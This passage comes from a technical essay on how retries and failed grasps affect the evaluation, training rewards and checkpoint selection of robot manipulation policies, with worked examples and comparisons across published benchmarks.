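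A robot that hardly moves gets excellent scores on all of these measures. Mai and colleagues encountered this on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. π0.5 succeeded in 44.3% of 2,000 episodes, and LingBot-VA, which predicts future images before choosing its actions, succeeded in 81.6%. The average acceleration score was 0.0135 in π0.5's failures and 0.0173 in LingBot-VA's successes, so the failures were smoother by this measure.

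To detect such cases, the researchers flagged episodes in which the average change between commands was very small. The flag applied to 95.3% of π0.5's failures and 32.9% of LingBot-VA's. It also applied to a quarter of each policy's successes, so a flagged arm didn't necessarily stand still. But π0.5's commands changed about 40% less per step in failures than in successes. This seems to be a different kind of failure from the repetition loops on the SO-101 arm, where the robots kept moving to little effect.

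Other measures can reward inactivity too. Ji and colleagues rejected an early efficiency score that penalised changes in progress, because a robot that did nothing would have scored highest. A motionless robot would also break few of the limits in SafeVLA-Bench. Fan and colleagues checked for this and found that, for most policies and task groups, the robot touched something in every episode. For the rest, at most 7.2% of episodes had no contact.

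Smoothness is a poor measure of lost progress, even when robots move. On LIBERO, Cosmos Policy and FastWAM had similar average acceleration scores (0.104 and 0.098) and success rates (98.0% and 95.3%). But the target moved further from its goal in an average of 24 steps per episode with Cosmos Policy and 37 with FastWAM. One slow detour can add dozens of these steps, so they can't be used as a count of retries.

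### Which measures follow retrying

| Measure | What a retry does to it | What else changes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finger contact and gripper opening | At least one changes with most grasp retries | Deliberate regrasps |
| Peak force | Rises only if the new attempt is the hardest so far | One rough first attempt, errors in simulated contact |
| Bystander movement | Gives the robot another chance to hit something | Crowded scenes |
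| Tilt of a held object | Usually little | How the policy holds and carries objects |
| Regression | Rises if the failed attempt lost progress | Slow recovery, errors in the progress estimate |
| Path efficiency | Falls if the failed attempt lost progress | Necessary detours, errors in the progress estimate |
| Stagnation | Rises during misses that change nothing | Slow movement, hesitation, waiting for the policy to compute |
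| Steps in which the target moves away from its goal | Rises after a drop or a bad push | Detours |
| Smoothness | May worsen if the robot corrects itself abruptly | Speed, stalling, the way the policy issues commands |

A policy can look rough on peak force and bystander movement just because it tries more often. If each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a limit, an episode with five attempts has a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% chance, even though the robot is equally gentle each time. Failed episodes usually run until time is up, which leaves room for more attempts. This might partly explain why 58% of failed episodes in SafeVLA-Bench broke a limit, compared with 22% of successful ones.

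If evaluators logged the peak force and the movement of other objects separately for each attempt, they could tell whether a policy is rough or just makes many attempts. SafeVLA-Bench already stores forces, object positions and gripper contact at every step, so they could do this without running the robots again.

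## Which recovery behaviours does training on episode success favour?

A success check can shape a policy as well as measure it. Developers can use the check to pick out the policy's successful runs as examples to imitate, or as the reward in reinforcement learning. They can also use it to decide which saved version of a policy to keep, which the next section covers.

Imitation learning on runs filtered for success copies all the movements in those runs, including failed grasps, while reinforcement learning adjusts movements according to what followed them.

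### What imitation copies from a successful run

Training by imitation breaks each recorded run into steps. At each step, the policy learns to output the action the robot took, given what the robot saw. Suppose the gripper misses a cup twice and lifts it on the third try. If developers add the policy's own successes to its training data, this happens:

1. The success check passes, so the filter keeps the whole run.
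2. Training turns the run into several hundred examples. Some pair the starting scene with the approach that missed, and others pair the scene after a miss with another miss.
3. The policy becomes more likely to try again after a miss, but also more likely to miss in the same way.

Messy runs also supply more training examples per run because they last longer and each step is one example. If eight clean successes take 200 steps each and two three-attempt successes take 600 steps each, the messy runs are a fifth of the runs but 43% of the examples (1,200 of 2,800).

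Allowing retries weakens the filter too. Take the earlier policy whose attempts each succeed 40% of the time. If an episode has room for only one attempt, every run that passes the filter starts with a good grasp. With room for two, 0.4 / 0.64 = 62.5% of the successful runs do. With room for six, the share is 0.4 / 0.953 = 42%, barely higher than before filtering. A policy that faithfully copied the first grasps in those runs would hardly improve at them. (This assumes that the grasp itself decides the outcome. If luck or the scene decides some of them, even the one-attempt filter helps less.)

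If developers discarded every run that contains a failed attempt, the policy would have no examples of recovery to learn from. Peng and colleagues describe how a policy trained on uninterrupted successes can miss the object and carry on to the destination with nothing in its gripper. They suspect that it relies too heavily on the position of the arm, which is much the same as it was during transport in the demonstrations.

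There is little direct evidence on whether adding unedited successes to the training data helps or hurts. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) tested this with a chess-playing robot. The researchers ran their best imitation-trained policy on new moves, then trained new policies on the demonstrations plus the recorded runs. Adding only the successful runs gave a lead of about three percentage points at two intermediate lengths of training, but not at the longest. No version beat demonstrations alone by more than the evaluation noise. These results measure only success, so they don't show whether the new policies retried more or less than the old one.

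### Labelling the steps inside a run

In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that training on unedited successful runs teaches a policy to repeat its errors. In their system, two people supervise twelve robots. One takes over by remote control when a robot gets into trouble, and the other watches the robots and resets the scenes. As the policy learns from these corrections, it gets better at recovering, and its own runs increasingly contain mistakes followed by recoveries. They argue that training on those runs would keep the success rate high but slow the robot down.

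Their remedy is a model called VLAC-CUT, which divides each run into four kinds of segment. Training keeps the segments in which the robot makes progress or recovers from an error, and drops those in which it idles or causes a failure. In the cup example, this would remove the approach that led to the miss and keep the movement from the miss to a good grasp, so the policy would learn how to recover from a miss without learning the approach that caused it.

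The table shows the results on three laboratory tasks: putting a beaker in a refrigerator, loading a plate into a reader, and moving four test tubes between racks. The last column shows a comparison policy that started from the same round-one version and used the same human corrections as the full method, but none of the segments from the robots' own runs.

| Task and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 2, corrections only |
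| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refrigerator, success | 20% | 45% | 80% | 60% |
| Refrigerator, execution time | 72.3 s | 85 s | 67.2 s | 65.6 s |
| Plate reader, success | 30% | 45% | 90% | 60% |
| Plate reader, execution time | 83.3 s | 91.4 s | 77.7 s | 85.1 s |
| Test tubes, success | 35% | 55% | 95% | 70% |
| Test tubes, execution time | 93 s | 105 s | 93.4 s | 90.7 s |

On all three tasks, execution time rose in the first round and fell in the second. Zhai and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the human corrections, which taught the policy to recover from states where it used to fail. They attribute the fall to the edited runs, which let the policy take correct actions more directly.

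The last column casts doubt on the second explanation. The policies trained without the edited runs also sped up, and on two of the three tasks they finished slightly faster than the full method. The edited runs clearly raised the success rate, by 20 to 30 percentage points. Neither version was trained on the same runs with the failures left in, so the claim that unedited runs teach repeated trial and error is plausible but not tested here.

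The tasks also count any drop as a failure, even if the robot picks the object up again, so the success rates exclude this common kind of recovery.

Labels like these depend on a model detecting when a run goes wrong. On held-out videos, VLAC-CUT scored 96% at picking out gains in progress but 39% at picking out losses, where 100% would be a perfect ranking. Losses are much rarer, which makes a high score harder to reach, and no other model in the test got above 22%. Still, the training data will presumably keep some failed grasps and lose some useful movements.

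Another option is to replace the bad actions instead of removing them. Xu and colleagues train the student policy for their simulated hand this way. The student controls half of the practice episodes, and every state it reaches is labelled with the action the teacher policy would have taken. They keep failed episodes in the data because the labels turn a failed grasp into an example of what to do instead. The method needs a better policy to supply the labels, and the student still relies on retries somewhat more than its teacher does. On new objects, 19.4% of the student's successes came after the first attempt, compared with 14.1% of the teacher's.

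### A reward that ignores time

In reinforcement learning, a failed grasp counts against a policy if it makes success less likely. It counts less when the robot can recover easily.

Suppose the reward is 1 for success, 0 for failure, and nothing else. A clean success at step 200 and a three-attempt success at step 600 both earn 1. If the robot has time for k independent attempts, its average reward is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A small improvement in p raises this by

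k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

times as much. The table gives the gain in the success rate when p rises by one percentage point.

| Chance of success per attempt | Time for one attempt | Time for six attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1 point | About 0.47 points |
| 70% | 1 point | About 0.015 points |
| 90% | 1 point | About 0.00006 points |

When retries can make up for almost every missed grasp, better grasping hardly changes the reward. Real retries succeed less often than independent ones would, so this effect is weaker in practice, but it should go in the same direction.

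Many recent systems train VLAs with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs the policy several times from the same start and compares each run's reward with the group's average. With a binary reward, if seven of eight runs succeed, all seven get the same credit however many attempts they took. If all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the group provides no training signal. This happens in about 68% of groups for a policy with a 95.3% success rate. *PolicyTrim* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out both that binary rewards don't distinguish short successes from long ones and that the signal fades as the success rate rises.

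Some rewards are designed to encourage persistence. *RoboHarness-RL* subtracts a penalty if the robot stalls after a failed completion check. The penalty is at most half the reward for success, so every success still ranks above every failure, but a failure in which the robot keeps acting ranks above one in which it stalls. The designers added the penalty because many groups of episodes contained only failures, which gave no training signal.

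This could explain why the policy made more attempts in its failed episodes after training than before. But the earlier policy had had no reinforcement learning at all, so the success reward may also have contributed.

### What discounting changes

Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step. A success at step t is then worth γᵗ.

| Discount factor | Clean success at step 200 | Three-attempt success at step 600 |
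| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no discounting) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.002 |

With γ = 0.999, a method that succeeds at step 200 in 67% of episodes and fails in the rest is worth as much as one that always succeeds at step 600. With γ = 0.99, the first method needs to succeed in only 1.8% of episodes. Few people would want a robot that fails 98% of the time but is faster when it succeeds, so strong discounting can do more harm than the retries it discourages.

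Discounting also affects which kind of retry has the higher expected return. Suppose a robot has missed a grasp and has one more try. It can repeat the grasp quickly, taking 50 steps with a 50% chance of success, or back away and look again, taking 200 steps with a 70% chance.

| Discount factor | Quick repeat | Careful retry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

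The careful retry scores higher with mild or no discounting, but the quick repeat scores much higher with γ = 0.99. A reward for early success can therefore encourage hasty retries as well as clean first grasps. It also ignores the number of attempts, so one slow, careful grasp that succeeds at step 600 gets the same reward as three quick grasps, the last of which succeeds at the same step.

Discounting applies per step, so how quickly it reduces a reward's value in seconds depends on the robot's control rate. Two hundred steps take 4 seconds at 50 commands per second and 20 seconds at 10.

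### A cost for every step

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, charge for time directly. Their reward is:

- −1 at every step before the last
- 0 at the last step if the episode succeeds
- −C at the last step if it fails, where C is a large constant

A success after T steps therefore costs about T. Let L be the total cost of a failed episode, including both its steps and the penalty C. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time in 600 steps beats one that succeeds 85% of the time in 200 steps if

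0.95 × 600 + 0.05L < 0.85 × 200 + 0.15L,

which means L > 4,000. At 50 commands per second, the rate of the robots in the study, 4,000 steps take 80 seconds. The shortest time limit among the study's tasks was 200 seconds, or 10,000 steps, so a timeout would exceed 4,000 even without the penalty. In that setting, the reward puts reliability well ahead of speed.

It also makes unpromising retries worthwhile. Suppose a robot can give up at once, at a cost of C, or spend 200 steps on one more try that succeeds with probability a. Trying again is better if

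200 + (1 − a)C < C,

or a > 200/C. If C is 4,000, a 5% chance is enough. This reward prefers a clean grasp to a messy recovery, but it prefers long odds to giving up.

The training method uses a separate model, trained to predict how many steps remain until success, instead of maximising this return directly. The advantage of a stretch of actions is the predicted steps remaining before it, minus those remaining after it, minus the steps it used. The table applies this formula to three invented stretches of 50 steps each.

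| What the robot does | Steps remaining before | Steps remaining after | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasps the cup cleanly | 200 | 140 | +10 |
| Misses and knocks the cup away | 200 | 350 | −200 |
| Reaches the cup again and grips it | 350 | 260 | +40 |

Training adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input, depending on whether the advantage passes a threshold set for each task. Actions from human corrections are always labelled positive. The policy learns to imitate all the actions, good and bad, given their labels. The miss stays in the data under the negative label, but developers normally give the policy the positive label when it runs.

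The robots got faster with practice. On a task of folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues ran two rounds of practice without human corrections, collecting 300 runs in each. The first round raised the success rate above 90%. The second mainly improved throughput, which ended about 50% higher than before practice. On harder laundry and on making espresso, practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. On box assembly, throughput fell after the first round, then rose to about twice its original level after the second.

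Once success levels off, higher throughput must come mostly from shorter episodes. Fewer failed grasps would shorten them, but so would moving faster or hesitating less, and throughput doesn't distinguish these.

The training method mattered as well as the reward. Amin and colleagues also tried advantage-weighted regression, which imitates actions with a high advantage more strongly and largely ignores the rest. Trained this way on the same robot data, the policy had a reasonable success rate on the T-shirts and shorts but was much slower.

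Another of their experiments shows how much the success check can change behaviour. They counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up, and they started the robot from a position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 runs, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. Counting every dropped object as a failure might similarly remove drops, but it would also stop rewarding the robot for picking the objects back up.

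### Credit for the time left

The reward used by Xu and colleagues favours early success for a more technical reason. At each step, their simulated hand earns up to 1 point according to how high it has lifted the object. The episode ends as soon as the lift counts as successful, so without a correction the hand would lose the points it could have earned by continuing to hold the object. They therefore add

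γ + γ² + … + γᴺ

at the moment of success, where N is the number of steps left and γ = 0.99. This pays the hand as if it had gone on earning one point per step until time ran out.

An episode lasts up to 200 steps, or 20 seconds. Success after 5 seconds leaves 150 steps and earns a bonus of 77.1, while success after 15 seconds leaves 50 steps and earns 39.1. Discounted back to the start of the episode, these bonuses are worth 46.6 and 8.7, so a retry that delays success from 5 to 15 seconds loses about four fifths of the discounted bonus.

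Even so, the policy's recovered successes show that it learned to retry. This makes sense because a late success still earns far more reward than no success. The reward has no term for force, contact or the number of attempts, so a hand could push the object around and lose reward only through the time this took, unless it triggered one of the failure rules, which give no reward for that step.

### Training the retry itself

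Peng and colleagues train a separate policy for retries. They split the demonstrations into grasping and transport, and train one policy on each part. The retry policy starts as a copy of the grasping policy and is trained further with reinforcement learning. To train it, the simulator puts the arm in a pose from early in transport but leaves the object where it was, as if the robot had missed the grasp and moved on.

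Each practice run ends at the first contact that registers as a grasp attempt. The reward is 1 if the object stays in the gripper during a lift and 0 if it doesn't. This is much closer to a reward per attempt than a reward per episode, so the policy can't earn it by fumbling with the object until a grasp holds. But there is no penalty for closing the gripper on nothing, or for taking longer or gripping harder than necessary.

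On a version of the LIBERO benchmark with suction grippers, the full system raised the success rate of a VLA called VLA-Adapter from 69.2% to 87.6%, and that of π0.5 from 85.9% to 92.4%. On ordinary LIBERO, VLA-Adapter rose from 91.0% to 98.6% and π0.5 from 92.1% to 98.3%. The average gains on real robots were 25.0 and 21.7 percentage points. These figures cover the whole system, including a controller that uses force to detect a lost object and call the retry policy, so some of the gain may come from detecting failures rather than from better retries.

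Hao and colleagues change the policy between attempts. After a failure, their method:

1. estimates how promising each moment of the attempt was, using a model trained on rewards that stay negative until the task is complete;
2. marks the stretches of action in which this estimate fell the most;
3. samples other actions the policy might have taken at those moments and keeps the ones the model rates highest;
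4. briefly trains the policy to prefer those actions to the ones that seem to have caused the failure.

Further comparisons across the six test settings mentioned earlier show which parts of this matter.

| What the policy learns from after a failure | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (plain retries) | 68.3% |
| Bad actions and better alternatives | 74.9% |
| Better alternatives only | 72.9% |
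| Bad actions only | 61.3% |
| Every action in the attempt treated as bad, with better alternatives | 72.0% |

All the versions that learn from failures also add small random movements. Learning only what to avoid did worse than plain retries, with a success rate of 44.0% on door opening compared with 80.7%. Penalising a failed grasp may therefore do little good unless the policy also has something better to copy.

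Judging by the earlier figures, most of the gain over a single attempt in simulation came simply from allowing retries. On three real tasks, the full method beat a single attempt by an average of 11.7 points.

Hao and colleagues also use the successful runs, including recoveries, for longer-term training. They warn that copying everything can make the policy worse, since these runs may contain stalls and partial failures, so they weight each action by exp(advantage/η), where η is a constant. An action with an advantage of −η gets a weight of 0.37, while one with an advantage of +η gets 2.7, so a failed grasp inside a successful run has less influence than the recovery that followed it. The negative reward at each step penalises delay, but nothing in the method penalises force, moving other objects, or the number of attempts as such.

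### Does binary success breed flailing?

A brief search found no published experiment that trained the same policy with and without a penalty on attempts. The nearest comparisons penalise time instead.

*Z-1* (Zioneer Robot Team, 2026) compares three ways of training a policy based on π0.5 to move an object from a stove to a counter in simulation. One uses a plain binary reward. The other two scale down the reward for success as the episode goes on. These two differ only when every run in a group succeeds. Reward Penalty compares each run with the group's average, so successes slower than average count as bad examples. The version the team prefers compares each run with the slowest one, so faster successes earn extra credit but no success counts as a bad example.

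Both time-sensitive versions reached higher success rates during training than the binary reward and shortened the episodes. Reward Penalty shortened them a lot, but its success rate rose more slowly. These training curves cover a single task, so they are modest evidence, but they suggest that a binary reward leaves avoidable steps in place and that punishing slow successes too hard can hinder learning to succeed.

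Wang and colleagues found a similar danger when they trained π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial. Their reward gives extra credit for finishing under a step budget, set at about 1.3 times the starting policy's average.

| Training | Success rate | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 97.8% | 108.3 |
| Reward for success and saved steps | 93.7% | 81.7 |
| The same, with a penalty for unusual episode lengths | 97.5% | 61.6 |

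Without a penalty on successes much shorter or longer than the group's average, the policy learned shortcuts that sometimes worked by luck but not reliably. The penalty removes the incentive to learn such shortcuts. It could also discourage a rare, long recovery, though the overall success rate shows no sign of harm.

After further training on a few demonstrations, the full method roughly halved the time a real arm took on three tasks, without lowering success. It also did at least as well as the starting policy on two tasks in which the target moved during the grasp. So a faster policy need not be worse at responding to disturbances.

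Wang and colleagues did not include a version trained only on binary success in this comparison. The starting policy learned by imitation, so a binary reward can't have caused its extra steps.

I think training on binary success permits flailing more than it causes it. Once retries work well, a binary reward removes much of the incentive to improve first attempts. But a policy gains nothing from missing on purpose, and a miss that loses the object or uses up the remaining time still lowers its reward. The case that training causes flailing is stronger for imitation learning, which trains the policy to copy the failed grasps in successful runs, but the comparison that would settle the question is missing there too.

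A time penalty can't replace that experiment, because a robot could halve its episode length by moving twice as fast and still miss twice before every success. For a direct test, researchers would train several copies of one policy from the same checkpoint, some on binary success, some with a penalty per step, and some with a penalty per failed attempt. They would then compare first-attempt success, overall success and attempts per episode, including failed episodes. A less demanding version could use the method Fan and colleagues used to make π0.5 disturb fewer objects. Researchers would pair a one-attempt success with a three-attempt success from the same starting scene and train the policy to prefer the one-attempt success.

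## Does credit for late success change which model is chosen?

Training usually produces many checkpoints, which are versions of the policy saved at different points. Developers often run several of them and keep the one with the highest success rate. This favours any trait that raises the success rate, even if training never rewarded it. If one checkpoint regrasps after a miss and another freezes, developers are more likely to keep the one that regrasps.

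The size of this advantage depends on the time limit, as three hypothetical checkpoints illustrate. Checkpoint A is careful but freezes after a miss, while B and C retry. C is fast and clumsy. For both B and C, retries succeed less often than first attempts, as is usually the case in practice.

| Checkpoint | Time per attempt | First attempt succeeds | Each retry succeeds | Success rate, 15 s limit | Success rate, 60 s limit |
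| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 s | 80% | Never retries | 80% | 80% |
| B | 10 s | 60% | 20% | 60% | 87% |
| C | 5 s | 35% | 15% | 53% | 89% |

The longer limit reverses the order of all three models. With a 40-second limit, they would be within one percentage point of each other. A developer who tests with a 60-second limit would choose C, although 61% of its successes follow at least one failed attempt. That could be the right choice for moving socks, but probably not wine glasses. If the developer then trains further on C's successful runs, the next version may also learn its clumsy first grasps.

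Real policies that recover more often can also succeed more often. *RaC* (2025) describes a method for teaching policies to back out of mistakes and correct them. For policies from its later training rounds, success rose roughly in line with the number of recovery movements, and successful runs tended to be longer. But in one unusually long run that also counts as a success, the arms never backed out and kept pushing with excessive force until the part went in.

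### Why developers rely on the success rate

*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) defines a checkpoint's quality as the probability that it reaches a successful state by the time limit T. This is F(T), the height of the time-to-success curve at T, so success on the last possible step gets full credit.

Measuring a policy's success rate takes many robot runs, so the paper proposes a substitute that needs fewer. It compares the actions a policy predicts with those in recorded successful runs, ignores deviations within the normal range for similar situations, and gives later predictions less weight after a large deviation. On eight simulated tasks, the correlation between its ranking of checkpoints and their actual success rates averaged 0.83, compared with 0.52 for validation loss (the policy's error on demonstrations kept out of training). But the method is still meant to predict F(T), so with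 T set to 60 seconds, a perfect predictor would choose checkpoint C.

Validation loss and similar measures of error can be poor predictors of success on a real robot. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared such measures for 82 checkpoints with the results of 930 runs on a low-cost arm. Among checkpoints trained on the same number of demonstrations, error in predicting the actions in unseen demonstrations had no clear relation to success. Across five types of policy trained on 200 demonstrations, lower error was associated with less success. The type with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs, mostly because the arm never left its starting position. The demonstrations couldn't include this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. Part of the reversal comes from scoring some policies over longer predictions than others, but Cowling concludes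 that these errors can't replace tests on the robot.

Choosing by success rate also makes the chosen model look better than it is. *WireCraft* (2026), a simulated benchmark for handling cables and connectors, kept the three checkpoints of each policy that most often reached the target during training. It describes the resulting scores as optimistic because they come from the same evaluation runs used to choose the checkpoints. For example, if ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80% and each gets 20 test episodes, the best score will average about 93%.

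### One set of runs, three different winners

Arkhangelskiy's *PhAIL* benchmark shows how much a ranking can depend on what evaluators reward. A robot arm moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Arkhangelskiy trained four policies on the same 449 demonstrations: π0.5, ACT, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.6, a VLA from NVIDIA. The benchmark contains about 990 episodes, including 396 in which a person operated the same arm by remote control. Software chose at random which policy ran next, and the person supervising the robot didn't know which one was running.

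The table shows the three better policies on four measures. SmolVLA was clearly the worst of the four.

| Policy | Items placed within 30 s | Restricted mean time per item | Human-relative throughput | Chance of beating the human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 47% | 77.7 s | **13.8%** | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | **51%** | **77.2 s** | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| ACT | 44% | 100.9 s | 10.5% | **13.4%** |

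The restricted mean here uses a limit of 240 seconds. Human-relative throughput is the ratio of the human operator's restricted mean to the policy's, calculated for each of the four kinds of object and then averaged. The last column gives the chance that the policy places a randomly chosen item faster than the human places another one.

ACT comes third on throughput but first in the comparison with the human. All the policies were slow. The human operator averaged 10.5 seconds per item, so even the best policy took about seven times as long. (By that average, the time limit was about three times what the operator needed. The tenfold allowance mentioned earlier assumes a human pace of 2.7 seconds per item.)

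ACT can be both first and third because its time-to-success curve crosses the others. It places more items early, while π0.5 and GR00T place more later. Each measure in the table gives different weight to different parts of the curve, roughly

score = ∫ w(t) F(t) dt,

where w(t) is the weight given to time t. Success within 30 seconds puts all the weight at one moment. The restricted mean weights all times up to 240 seconds equally. The comparison with the human weights each moment by how often the human finishes then, so the first few seconds count most.

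If one policy's curve is higher at every time, that policy wins whatever the weights. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the weights, and more data won't settle it. Someone has to decide how much an early success is worth compared with a late one. ACT is probably the better choice for a packing line that sends every item not placed within ten seconds to a person, while π0.5 or GR00T may be better for an unattended robot working overnight.

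Some of these differences are also uncertain. Statistical tests distinguished ACT's curve from those of π0.5 and GR00T, but did not distinguish those two from each other. In direct comparisons between any two of the three, each was faster about half the time. Whether GR00T or π0.5 completed more items also depended on the position of the outside camera. With the camera on the same side as the destination bin, GR00T completed 57.8% of its items and π0.5 completed 51.1%. With the camera on the opposite side, GR00T completed 35.6% and π0.5 completed 45.0%.

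Arkhangelskiy doesn't report the number of attempts. The policies fell furthest behind the human on their slowest items. This would happen if a minority of items needed many attempts, but long pauses or slow searching could produce the same pattern.

### When people grade the successes

In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran three VLAs on four simulated tasks with 500 scenes each, which produced 908 successes. Two engineers watched every success and graded its quality as high, medium or low, and a third expert settled disagreements.

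The grades depend partly on retries. For picking up an object, a high grade requires a direct approach with no hesitation or drops. A medium grade allows one drop or a second try. A low grade covers long delays, several drops and repeated failed attempts.

The next table compares two of the models, π0 and SpatialVLA.

| Task | π0 successes | High / medium / low | SpatialVLA successes | High / medium / low |
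| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up an object | 161 | 51 / 26 / 84 | 191 | 132 / 31 / 28 |
| Move one object near another | 60 | 16 / 9 / 35 | 104 | 55 / 17 / 32 |
| Put an object in another | 72 | 25 / 28 / 19 | 42 | 24 / 16 / 2 |
| Put an object on another | 93 | 39 / 16 / 38 | 69 | 30 / 19 / 20 |

On the four tasks combined, π0 and SpatialVLA have almost the same success rate, 19.3% and 20.3%. But SpatialVLA has 241 high-quality successes, compared with 131 for π0. Nearly half of π0's successes received a low grade, while a fifth of SpatialVLA's did.

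π0 has the higher success rate on the last two tasks. Counting only high-quality successes cuts its lead from 30 to 1 when putting an object in another, and from 24 to 9 when putting an object on another. It doesn't reverse the order of these two models on any task. The only clear change of order involves the third model, OpenVLA. It succeeded more often than π0 at moving one object near another (69 times against 60), but had only 7 high-quality successes against π0's 16. Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance.

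All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and even the best succeeded in under 40% of scenes on its best task. Newer models may differ from one another less, or in other ways. The grades also cover much more than retries. For instance, a robot moving one object near another could get a low grade for leaving the moved object turned the wrong way, even if it grasped it perfectly the first time.

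### Success rate as a way to tell policies apart

*RoboEval* tested six policies on eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. It measured success and 13 other things, including progress through the task, smoothness, collisions, slips and distance moved. The policy with the highest success rate on a task was also the best on another measure in only 34 of 104 comparisons (33%), one for each task and measure. Choosing one of the six policies at random would give about 17%, so success does go with better performance on the other measures, but not very strongly.

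In a box-packing task, π0.5 succeeded 54% of the time and ACT 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. But π0.5's hands travelled an average of 4.6 metres per episode, compared with 1.7 for ACT, and jerked four times as much. A developer who looked only at success rate might choose π0.5 without knowing about the extra movement and jerkiness.

Repeated grasping could account for some of the extra distance, but probably not for all the jerkiness, because jerkiness is averaged over the whole motion. The number of slips per episode was similar (0.44 for π0.5 and 0.28 for ACT, with overlapping margins of error). Jerky motion is also not necessarily a fault, since the human demonstrations of this task were about as jerky as π0.5.

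Inactivity can improve these scores, just as it improves smoothness. X-VLA had the fewest slips in the box-packing task, at 0.14 per episode, but succeeded only 2% of the time. Some of the comparisons that the most successful policy lost may therefore be weak evidence of how well it handles objects.

*RoboEval* also found that success rate distinguished the policies better than any other measure. It compared the measures by their coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across policies divided by the mean. Success rate had a coefficient of at least 1.0 in every condition, while the number of slips and the length of the run in control steps varied little. This is a good reason to keep success as the main measure, at least when some policies can do a task and others mostly can't.

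But this way of comparing measures favours success rates when most of them are low. The six success rates on the box-packing task were 54%, 48%, 12%, 4%, 2% and 0%, which give a coefficient of variation of about 1.1. The corresponding failure rates contain the same information, but their coefficient is about 0.3 because their mean is much higher. The coefficient also doesn't show whether a measure can separate the two best policies, which is often what developers need to know. Success rate couldn't separate them on this task.

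### Telling policies apart with fewer trials

Partial credit can help when success rates are too close or too low to separate policies. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a test that compares two policies while the trials are still running and stops once it has enough evidence. Each trial gets a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of steps completed. The evidence that the new policy is better starts at 1, and each pair of trials multiplies it by

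1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the test adjusts using earlier trials. The test stops when the evidence reaches 20. If the new policy is in fact no better, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%.

Suppose both policies fail an eight-step task, but the new one completes six steps and the old one two. With binary success, both score 0 and the evidence doesn't change. With partial credit, their scores differ by 0.5, so if ξ = 0.5 the evidence grows by a factor of 1.25, and fourteen such pairs in a row would be enough to stop testing.

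Snyder and colleagues applied the test to existing results for two policies on five simulated and five real-robot tasks. One policy was trained broadly before specialising in the task, and the other was trained only on that task. Comparing them took 598 simulated and 286 real trials with partial credit, compared with 1,280 and 376 using the best method for binary success. On two of the real tasks, cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, partial credit distinguished the policies within 36 trials each, while binary success had not after 50.

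The partial credit in these tests rewards progress through the task and doesn't penalise retries. A robot that drops the apple four times before completing a step gets the same credit for that step as one that never drops it. The test would work with any score between 0 and 1, including one that gives less credit for late attempts, but a different score might favour a different policy.

### How much of this is due to retries?

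These studies show that policies can rank differently depending on how much weight evaluators give to speed, smoothness and human judgements of quality. They provide much less evidence that retries change the ranking.

Valle and colleagues come closest, because their definitions of quality mention drops and repeated attempts. But they don't count these separately, so we can't tell how many of π0's 176 low grades were due to retries. Smoothness alone predicts the grades fairly well. When π0 succeeded at picking up objects, a measure of how much the hand's velocity changed had a correlation of 0.70 with the grades, and smoother runs got better grades. Retries could still have affected the grades, since a robot that misses and regrasps will often move less smoothly too.

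People also care about precision. In *Shades of Success*, human ratings of successful runs correlated at 0.61 with a score for how precisely the robot kept objects in the right positions relative to one another. A robot can lose points by pushing a box out of place while inserting a peg, even if it never lets go of the peg.

Unequal time for retries can also skew comparisons. *MolmoSpaces* gave one policy, CAP, a much shorter horizon than π0 and its relatives. CAP normally relies on a vision-language model to supervise its retries, but the main tests didn't use one. Differences in the chance to retry could therefore explain part of any gap between CAP and the π policies.

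The most direct evidence comes from the two studies that separated first attempts from later ones. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, counting retries changed which version of π0 led, but chance could explain the margins. In the study by Xu and colleagues, most of their policy's lead came from retries, but the policy also led on first attempts.

Retries can therefore greatly change the size of a lead, and they could plausibly change the winner when policies are close. This is hard to show with as few trials as robotics papers typically use. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on real-robot VLAs and found that they usually used 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between two policies would take roughly 600 to 1,500 trials of each. In many such comparisons, chance probably affects the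 choice of model at least as much as credit for retries does.

The *PhAIL* recordings could allow a better test without new robot runs. They include video and gripper signals for every episode, and Arkhangelskiy's software already uses those signals to detect releases and accidental drops. Researchers could count the failed grasps before each successful placement, rank the four policies by first-attempt success, and compare that ranking with the one based on success within 30 seconds. Repeating the comparison on random resamples of the episodes would show how often chance alone changes which policy ranks first.

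## How should retries enter the score?

Some evaluators already penalize retries, either directly or through the time they take. Different rules can rank the same two policies in opposite orders, and some can give a robot a better score for giving up.

### Half a point per retry

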